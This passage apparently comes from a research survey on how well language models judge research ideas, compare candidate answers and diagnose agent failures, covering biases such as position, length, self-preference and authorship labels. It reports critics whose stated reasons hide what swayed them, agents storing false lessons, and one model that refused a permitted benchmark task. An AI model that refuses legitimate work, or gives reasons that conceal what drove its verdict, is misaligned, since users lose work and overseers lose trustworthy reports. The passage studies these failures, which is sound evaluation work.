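The 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement across all levels of confidence was 49%, so discussion alone didn't improve it. Agreement among the most confident judgements rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from leaving out proposals where researchers were unsure or saw little difference.

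Even on these clear cases, the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored only between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would also score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead could be luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that its lead is real. It made a similar gain when it scored one proposal at a time.

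Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its 60% accuracy overall implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below chance. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, so the prompt caused part of the shortfall. Even with chance accuracy on those pairs (9 out of 18), though, Fable 5 would have been right on only about 65% of all pairs.

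Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but both performed near chance at predicting which research idea would turn out better. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

Arguably, neither the people nor the models had enough time or information. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them with a colleague, or about ten minutes per proposal. Each model judged alone and typically wrote no more than a few thousand tokens per comparison. Researchers would normally read the related papers before committing four months to a project. TASTE is therefore better evidence about quick first opinions than about what people or models could conclude after a week of study.

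More time would help with some disagreements more than others. According to Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. But in 21% the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can show which weights are right.

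### Judging one proposal at a time

A critic comparing two proposals has to prefer one, even if both are bad, whereas a critic judging proposals one at a time can approve them all. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models come close to approving everything. They extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and removed the results. Twelve models then judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the plans that reviewers had rated sound and 74.0% of those rated unsound.

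A stricter prompt told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. They then approved only 19.9% of the unsound plans, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. The strict prompt made the models reject more plans without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The average of their accuracy on sound plans and their accuracy on unsound plans was 58.9% with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%.

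The average combines very different results. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3% on this measure. GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6% to 50% because it rejected every plan. A team using such a filter would need to test its model and prompt together on plans the team has already judged.

A critic that approves too many proposals is also little help in choosing between them. If it judges one sound and one unsound plan at the ordinary prompt's average rates, it gives both the same verdict about 70% of the time.

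The reviewers had seen complete papers, so their ratings could partly reflect results that the models never saw. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without the results. The models approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers considered unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved of those in this set that the original reviewers had rated unsound. The models can recognise severe flaws, though GPT-5.4 has difficulty with subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound plans experiments that badly mismatched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

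SoundnessBench tests the decision about whether an experiment is worth running in its present form. It doesn't test whether the idea will succeed, since a well-designed experiment can show that an idea doesn't work.

A study of management research used four tiers instead of two. Frontier models placed 31% of research pitches in the right tier, compared with 42% for panels of experts and up to 59% for fine-tuned models. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time if the tiers were equally common. These scores can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs, but fine-tuned models again did much better than both untuned models and people.

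Citations are an easier outcome to test against, because nobody has to recruit experts or run experiments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had models read summaries of two papers and rank them by "citation velocity", the rate at which a paper collects citations, and found the models "quite bad" at it. The researchers suspect that citation velocity is a flawed measure of research taste. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are well known, so a critic could recognise the better idea and still make the wrong prediction.

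### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

Models do much better when they can run an experiment, see the result and choose again. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or improving a pre-trained model. The model described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, so a model couldn't do better just by being a better programmer.

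Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and limits. They couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, but they had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field beforehand. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard for the models to beat.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match an expert. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average includes all six attempts at each task it accepted, so one lucky run can't explain the result. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for every model barely changed its multiplier.

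The wide interval leaves the size of the advantage largely uncertain. On the same seven tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it is unclear whether it beat the experts. The measure also rewards reaching the expert's score quickly more than exceeding it. Between December 2025 and the study's publication in October 2026, the leading models' multiplier doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023.

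These results are consistent with the poor scores on TASTE, because the two tasks test different skills. In TasteVal a model can watch the measurements while an experiment runs, cancel it if it's going badly, and use what it has learned to make a better choice, so it doesn't need to know in advance which idea is best. A poor choice may waste only one of its 40 hours. On TASTE, a critic sees two written proposals, has to answer once, and never finds out whether it was right.

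A model could therefore do well on TasteVal with only average foresight, if it designs informative experiments and interprets the results well. The tasks also suit this approach, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked scores. A project that takes six months to produce its first result would give a model far fewer chances to correct itself.

### What makes a forecast work

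Predicting which idea will turn out better can be hard even when the outcome is measurable. Wen and colleagues took every label from benchmark results, and untuned models still predicted them badly. Training on past outcomes improved predictions in that study and for the much smaller model of Mule and colleagues. Both groups trained a critic to predict results in the same broad field as its examples, mostly for methods from published papers. Such a critic may be less reliable for ideas unlike anything in its training.

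A model can also succeed by seeing results between choices, without special training on past comparisons. None of these studies tests the same model on the same ideas with and without feedback, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback and how much from the choice of tasks. Even so, a team with no record of past outcomes would do better to run small pilot experiments than to rely on an untuned model's opinion of two written proposals.

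When the target is expert opinion, neither training nor feedback from experiments fully solves the problem. A critic trained to predict what a group of experts will prefer will learn their mistakes along with their good judgement. Experiments can correct a false belief about whether a technique works, but they can't resolve a disagreement about whether the question is worth answering.

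## Experiments that change the order, length or author of the candidates

Researchers can catch some of a critic's errors without knowing which candidate is better. They change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the candidates in a swap test, and ask the critic again. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, unless the candidates are equally good. Errors that the critic repeats both times go unnoticed.

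### Leaning towards a position and flipping

Two numbers describe the effect of order. The lean is how far one position's share of wins is from half when every pair is shown in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which a different candidate wins when the order is swapped. A critic can flip often and still have no lean if it wrongly picks the first candidate as often as the second.

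Zarei, Chang and colleagues measured both in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at nearly equal length. Four critics then compared the summaries in pairs and had to pick a winner. The researchers ran the test with the article before the summaries and again with it after them. The table gives four of the eight results.

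| Critic and layout | Same summary wins both times | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times | Flip rate | First position's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 76.3% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 72.9% | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 51.4% | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
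| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 46.8% | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 75.6% |

GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has almost no lean but flips on nearly a quarter of pairs, the lowest rate of the eight models. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at 53%.

The favoured position also depends on the prompt template. In seven of the eight results, critics favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, leaned towards the first summary when the article came first and towards the second when the article came last. A developer who rearranges a judging prompt needs to measure the position bias again.

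If f is the share of pairs on which the candidate shown first wins in both orders, and s is the share on which the candidate shown second wins in both orders, then the flip rate is f + s and the lean is half the difference between f and s. The lean is therefore never more than half the flip rate.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues reported leans from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The lean was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 had the same lean as Opus but flipped on 9.5% of pairs, compared with 3.8% for Opus.

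Some of these leans are too large to be consistent with the flip rates in the same paper. Qwen flipped on 18.9% of pairs, so its lean can't be more than about 0.095. The published figures may be the difference between the two positions' win rates, which is twice the lean as the paper defines it. In that case, Qwen's favoured position would have won about 60% of comparisons rather than the 69% that the definition implies. Ties could also have distorted the figures.

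### Repeatable but biased

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest biases of the 21 critics. They were also the two most repeatable of the 17 that Norman and colleagues tested with identical prompts, scoring 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1. A developer who checked only repeatability would have ranked them highest.

Zarei and colleagues found the same combination when they sent each prompt three times. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls but flipped on 45% to 47% of pairs when the order changed, so nearly all its flips came from position. GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15% of its verdicts between identical calls and flipped on 21% to 26% of pairs when the order changed, so ordinary inconsistency could explain more than half of its flips.

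A very high flip rate points to position even without repeated calls. Suppose a critic has a preferred candidate in each pair and names it with probability p, whatever the order. The chance that it names different candidates in two calls is

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. Awuni and colleagues used this limit on four open-weight critics from 2024. Google's Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which this kind of noise can't produce. A critic that ignored the content and picked the first candidate with probability q would flip on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which comes to about 79% when q is 0.88.

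Flips are more common when the critic finds the comparison hard. Norman and colleagues measured an average flip rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, at about 2%, presumably because they could work out most of JudgeBench's answers themselves.

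The summaries probably produced so many flips because they were so alike. They had similar lengths and covered the same articles, and the critics couldn't declare a tie. But similar wording didn't predict which pairs would flip. Flipped pairs averaged 0.876 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1, and stable pairs averaged 0.868.

### Averaging both orders and allowing ties

Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels the critic's position bias, but it turns every pair whose verdict flips with the order into a tie and discards any information the critic could provide about that pair. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and the article first, more than half the pairs would become ties.

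The verdicts that stay the same after the swap seem consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for circular preferences, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Among groups of three summaries with a stable winner in all three pairs, at most 1.7% were circular. In the worst setting, though, only 117 of 800 groups had three stable winners.

Letting the critic answer "equal", so that it didn't have to pick a winner when it saw no difference, did not reliably reduce disagreement between the two orders on its own. Outright flips became rarer in seven of the eight settings, but many pairs now got a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Counting those as disagreements too, the two orders disagreed more often in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, outright flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, while total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

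Offering a critic the option to answer "equal" can change its verdicts even when it almost never uses the option. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Repeating an identical prompt changed its verdicts far less, so the new wording seems to have strengthened its lean.

### Length

In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 critics on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every critic, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They cite research from 2023 in which length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts.

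That correlation is surprisingly close to zero. The MT-Bench answers came from models of very different strength, and the better answers were probably longer on average. If so, even an unbiased critic should show a positive correlation. Either a bias towards short answers or the calculation itself could have cancelled it out.

A raw correlation can also miss a bias that changes with the task. A critic that rewards length in essays and penalizes it in quick factual replies could show no overall correlation. Norman and colleagues used one template and one measure of length, and they warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

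The effect was much larger in the summary experiment. In the models' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, although the correlation was only about 0.25.

Some of the longer summaries' wins were probably deserved, because GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were typically only 23% of the requested length and a longer rival had room for many more of the article's facts. To reduce the difference in length, Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each draft and send the count back to the model until the summary came within 10% of the target. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, and winners averaged only about one word longer than losers.

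The 17-point drop doesn't measure bias alone, because rewriting a summary to a new length also changes what it says. Adding words without adding information would better isolate the effect of length, but padding can make an answer worse, and a critic would then be right to give it a lower score.

### Whether critics favour their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text, which suggests that recognition might cause the preference. But a model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. If a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's 70% of the time, but they are actually better 80% of the time, it is favouring them too little.

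Researchers can separate the two explanations by using tasks whose answers can be checked. They take pairs in which exactly one answer is right and split them by which model wrote the right one. Suppose the critic picks the right answer 90% of the time when it wrote that answer and 60% of the time when the other model did. The 90% could reflect good judgement, but the critic also chooses its own wrong answer in 40% of the pairs where the other model was right.

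Even that 40% isn't all self-preference. The critic got those questions wrong itself, so it would probably misjudge them whoever wrote the wrong answer. For a fair comparison, an experimenter can show it similar wrong answers from a third model. If it picks those 35% of the time, self-preference accounts for only the remaining five percentage points.

Research along these lines has traced much of critics' apparent self-preference to other causes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of the stronger models' self-preference reflected better answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to critics' difficulty judging the questions at all.

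Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of writing style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

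Seven of the ten critics gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other critics rated its selections highly too. Self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each critic, and excluding two critics that gave almost everything the same scores.

Removing style makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary use, where a model may recognise its own work by its style. The summary experiment provides a small check with normal prose, because GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries. With no ties allowed and the article placed last, its summaries won 53.7% of comparisons when it was the critic and 54.8% when other models were. The differences were similarly small in the other three versions of the test. This check covers only one model and would have missed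 an effect of one or two percentage points.

### Being told who wrote it

Labels clearly affected scores even where blind self-preference had disappeared. Chae and colleagues took selections that a critic had scored about equally and showed them again, labelled either as the critic's own or as another language model's. Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average compared with the "other" label, while the selection's true author had no measurable effect.

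All ten critics gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without any label, six critics raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

The pattern partly held for research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. Each candidate was scored separately, so these results don't show how often a label would change the winner of a direct comparison. The label's effects matter most when a model knows it is reviewing its own draft, since the same bias might make it reject good edits.

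### Preference for the same model family

Critics may also favour text from related models. Awuni and colleagues had four critics, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compare answers from all four families. No critic judged its own answers.

Comparing how often a critic picks its own model's answers with how often it picks the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none. This measure mostly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were the best in the set and Yi's were the worst.

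The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the critic. With flipped pairs counted as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when Qwen was the critic and 54.4% when the other three were. Yi's answers won 49.7% with Yi as the critic and 42.1% with the others, so both families' win rates were 7.6 percentage points higher with their own critic. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across all four was 6.7.

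Adding human judgements of the same pairs as a control didn't reduce the effect, though the two people whose labels were used agreed on only two thirds of the items. Averaging the two orders makes the preference look smaller, because a pair can't favour either family if the critic's choice changes with the order. On pairs where the choice stayed the same, the preference averaged 21.1 points. This isn't a corrected estimate, since some critics contributed many more such pairs than others.

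Critics may favor text from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. On average, a critic found each word or word fragment about twice as predictable in text from its own family, and accounting for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Good answers may also be easier to predict, so this doesn't prove that critics reward familiarity. But that explanation fits the experiment on story elements, where models couldn't show their own style and blind self-preference vanished.

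### Language

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics favour answers in English. Seven critics chose between a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The right answer was in English half the time.

Suppose a critic choosing between an English answer and a Swahili one is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili. The 20-point gap shows a preference for English, because poor Swahili alone would lower both figures. Most critics favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but they differed when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual critic, usually favoured the other language.

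Zhou and colleagues also asked whether this was just a preference for predictable text. In M-Prometheus, predictability explained some of the preference, but language still had an effect after they accounted for predictability. This remaining effect was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

### Labels that the critic never mentions

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) added a false label to each candidate and then swapped the labels. Six older critics gave a verdict and a short reason on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories.

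Claude 3 Haiku picked the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when the first was labelled "written recently (in 2025)" and the second "(in 1950)" than when the labels were swapped. The same swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points on stories and 30 on factual explanations. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its reasons. A date could matter a little for a factual explanation, which may be out of date, but it is irrelevant to the quality of a story.

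Labels about education also had large effects. Qwen3-235B favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points but mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. GPT-4o preferred factual answers to those of unknown origin by 18 points when they were labelled as an expert's and by 7 points when they were labelled as a human's.

Gender and ethnicity labels produced small shifts in both directions. These are net shifts, so they have the same weakness as the lean. A two-point shift could mean that two verdicts in a hundred changed, or that 16 changed one way and 14 the other.

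The stated reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced the verdict. The dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons when it judged factual explanations but in only 5% when it judged stories, although they shifted its choices by about 30 points in both cases. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of its reasons for judging factual explanations but shifted those choices by only 3 points. Someone who relies on a critic's explanations can therefore miss a strong bias or suspect one that has little overall effect.

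### Remedies and what they achieve

Telling a critic to ignore something isn't enough. In the language experiment, the prompt included an instruction to disregard the language of an answer, and most critics favoured English anyway. The experiment had no version without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little.

Hiding information from the critic is more dependable. A program can remove names, dates and qualifications before the critic sees the candidates, which would prevent shifts like the 0.43 points from authorship labels. Clues in the writing itself would remain, including familiar wording that may help candidates from the critic's own model family.

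Matching lengths reduced the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%, but it requires writing new candidates. Benchmark designers can do this by asking every model for 100 words, whereas a lawyer comparing two finished memos can't shorten one without changing what is under review.

For rankings, a position term in the Bradley-Terry model is an alternative to averaging the two orders. Cai and colleagues fit a separate term for each critic:

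log-odds that a candidate wins = d + b when it is first, and d − b when it is second

Here d is the candidate's advantage over its rival and b is the critic's bias towards the first position. With d = 1 and b = 2, the candidate wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 61%. Without the position bias it would win 73% of the time, so averaging the two orders understates the critic's preference.

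This method can work even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose the critic sees X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, and picks the first candidate each time. No ranking can account for all three wins, so the method estimates a preference for the first position. It assumes that each critic's position effect is equally strong on every pair. It also requires the prompt template to stay the same, because just moving the article reversed which position DeepSeek-V3.1 favored.

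Zarei and colleagues got their most consistent verdicts by combining the "equal" option with a separate analysis of each candidate. The critic first described each summary's strengths and weaknesses on four criteria without naming a winner. It then compared the two summaries on each criterion in both orders, using the same descriptions each time. Disagreement between the orders fell by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging the same criteria without the "equal" option or the separate analysis.

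But that starting point was unusually unstable. GPT-4o-mini had flipped on 82% of comparisons when judging by criterion with the article last, compared with 46% with the ordinary prompt. Relative to the ordinary prompt without ties, the combined method reduced disagreement in seven of the eight settings and raised it from 28% to 36% in the other. This comparison is approximate because one prompt asks for an overall winner and the other asks for a winner on each criterion.

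Much of the consistency also came from ties. The combined method gave a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. A critic that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent by this measure. Verdicts on which summary kept more of the important information still differed between the two orders on a median of 43% of comparisons, against 4% for fluency. Nobody compared the verdicts with human judgements, so the method may have made the critics more consistent without making them more accurate.

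Changing the critic may help more than changing the prompt. With the same prompt template and no remedy for order effects, Norman and colleagues measured flip rates on JudgeBench of 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Before using a critic, they recommend testing it with the candidates in both orders and at least three times with identical prompts. They also advise checking that any critic with repeatability above 0.95 has a lean below 0.10. That limit is loose for a close choice between two candidates, because a lean of 0.10 means that one position wins 60% of the time and requires a flip rate of at least 20%.

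## Checking written lessons against the record of what happened

A lesson contains claims about what happened, and these can be true or false whether or not the lesson later helps. Suppose the short median function returns the wrong answer for [1, 3, 2, 5], and the critic writes, "The function failed because it didn't sort the list." The trajectory shows that the function did sort the list, so anyone who reads it can reject the lesson. If the critic writes, "The function fails on lists of more than three numbers," nothing in the trajectory contradicts the lesson, but the cause it gives is wrong. Someone would have to run the function again, on a list of five numbers, to find that out.

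### Notes about the wrong object

The GPT-3.5 agent that kept writing about a tomato when its task involved a mug was one case in Dixit and colleagues' check of old Reflexion logs, which covered 134 simulated household tasks. The agent wrote at least one note on 50 of the tasks. On 16 of those, at least half the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. The agent wrote 121 notes on these 16 tasks, and none named the object it was supposed to handle.

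Dixit and colleagues call it "memory confabulation" when an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it, even though it sees the correct task at the start of every attempt. Many of the 121 notes were near-copies, so they represent closer to 16 separate mistakes than 121.

A result of zero is still suspicious, since even a confused agent should name the right object occasionally. The old logs also show that the agent eventually completed all 16 tasks, 12 of them after at most nine notes. When Dixit and colleagues reran the tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt, GPT-3.5 completed only 2 of the 16 within ten attempts. Taken at face value, these results mean that notes about the wrong object helped the agent complete ten tasks it otherwise couldn't.

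A simpler explanation is that the logs were matched to the wrong tasks. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each game's directory. If the old logs were numbered differently from that list of games, a note about a tomato and a microwave could be a sensible note about a different task. In their new runs, GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary Reflexion method named the right object in all 142 of its notes. That fits this explanation, though a better model could also account for it. Comparing the task sentence in each old log with the directory name would show whether the logs were mismatched.

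The evidence that the notes did harm is weak too. Dixit and colleagues count two of the 16 tasks as harmed because they took 7 and 8 trials in the old logs but only one each in the rerun without memory. But a Reflexion agent has no notes on its first trial, so wiping its memory could not have affected a task it solved on that trial. The same two tasks also took only one or two trials in the reruns that kept notes.

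Checking whether a lesson names the object is a crude test of whether the lesson is true. "Open the drawer before searching it" could be correct without mentioning the mug, and a lesson that mentions the mug can still be wrong about which step caused the failure.

### What pass or fail leaves out

Dixit and colleagues blame the false notes on feedback that shows only whether the agent passed or failed. Unit tests also show which check failed. With pass/fail feedback, the agent kept writing nearly identical notes on 16 of 50 household tasks (32%) and 55 of 67 online shopping tasks (82%), compared with 4 of 23 coding problems with unit tests (17%).

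There were so few coding problems that the gap between 32% and 17% could easily be due to chance. Coding also differs from shopping in many ways besides its feedback, and a repeated note isn't necessarily false. The wording of the shopping notes is better evidence. Of 218 notes on the stuck tasks, 121 described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price limit the agent had violated.

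In the proposed fix, a program picks out the failures instead of relying on the model to recall them. In the household tasks, the program lists every action that got the response "Nothing happens" and every action the agent kept repeating. The model must then explain those failures. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 named the right object in 134 of 156 notes (86%), and the share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. GPT-3.5 completed 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without any memory.

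The rise from 0% to 86% is partly due to the prompt, which restates the task and tells the model to name the exact objects. The fix also did little for the four stuck coding problems. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, before writing any notes. On the other two, it named the error every time but still failed, and its notes became more repetitive. Quoting the failed test guarantees that the note refers to a real event, but the model still has to work out why the test failed.

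### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers can test diagnosis by giving a model the log of a failed task and asking where the attempt went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of this kind, Who&When, built from 184 failures by teams of AI agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

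Across the whole benchmark, the best methods using GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On shorter logs from program-assembled teams, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing.

Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on part of the same benchmark. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones average 29. The long logs come from a team designed by hand. The guessing rates come from the original study.

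| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

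The percentages are consistent with samples of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long logs amounts to one log. The results show more clearly that these models usually identify the agent at fault but, on long logs, pick the wrong step more often than not. A lesson about "the browsing agent" may therefore concern the right part of the system but describe the wrong mistake.

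Finding the right step remains difficult even with a method designed for the task. *FALAT* (2026) reports that its method, which traces how later steps depend on earlier ones, found the right step in 46.0% of short logs and 29.1% of long ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The newer models in the table do about as well as the method, or better, with a plain prompt, though on a smaller sample.

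Some of the errors come from mixing up step numbers rather than misunderstanding the log. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the rules the human experts had followed. GPT-4o's accuracy on the long logs rose from 6% to 24%.

The labels used to score critics are also uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and doubted the label in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans and each had failed for its own reason. In seven cases they saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. Low scores therefore partly reflect failures that have no single cause, but one confident lesson about such a failure is still misleading.

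### How much of the record the critic sees

A log can omit the information that explains a decision. If an agent searches for the wrong year, it may have made the mistake itself, or an earlier agent may have given it the wrong year. A log that contains only what each agent wrote may not show which happened.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 220 failures from three agent systems. They recorded each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, along with the system's design and settings. They then removed parts of the record and asked for the diagnosis again.

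| What the critic sees | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No design or settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This is better evidence that detail helps than the comparison between household tasks and coding, because the failures stay the same and only the record changes. Detail helps most with finding the exact step, which the critic does almost twice as often with the full record as with outputs alone.

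Knowing the correct final answer also helps. Without it, accuracy on the full record fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for the agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for the step. A model reflecting on its own work in ordinary use usually has neither the answer nor a complete record of the system around it.

The critic had particular trouble finding early mistakes in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, where a central agent plans the work and directs the others. It located 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a web search fails twenty steps later, and then the failed search is the obvious thing to blame.

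### Testing the diagnosis by running the task again

Ma and colleagues treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis. For each diagnosis, their system returns to the suspected step three times, each time changing the plan or an instruction there and letting the agents continue. The diagnosis counts as supported if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make little or no progress.

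Tests of 234 diagnoses by GPT-4o, across three sets of tasks, supported 49, partly supported 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the change. Of the 111 diagnoses with a conclusive result, 41% were refuted.

In one refuted diagnosis, GPT-4o concluded that the browsing agent had failed to answer a question about a Florida train timetable because it couldn't find a data file. The log showed that the agent had already opened the file, and rerunning it with an instruction to open the file again changed nothing. Without the rerun, "make sure to locate the data file" would have looked like a sensible lesson.

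A successful rerun is weaker evidence than a refutation, because agents sometimes succeed by luck on a second try, and a better instruction can help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Reruns also require a system that can save its state and resume from any step. Chen and colleagues gained less from reruns, which raised accuracy on the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### How a guess becomes a rule

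These results suggest how false lessons arise. A verdict of "failed" after 29 steps rules out few possible causes, and several steps may look equally suspicious. The critic has to write a lesson, so it picks a plausible cause. The stored lesson may leave out any uncertainty about that cause, and on the next task the agent reads it as advice from experience.

A wrong lesson can prevent the agent from discovering the mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes a service always returns errors with a certain setting. The agent stops using that setting, so it never finds out that the setting works.

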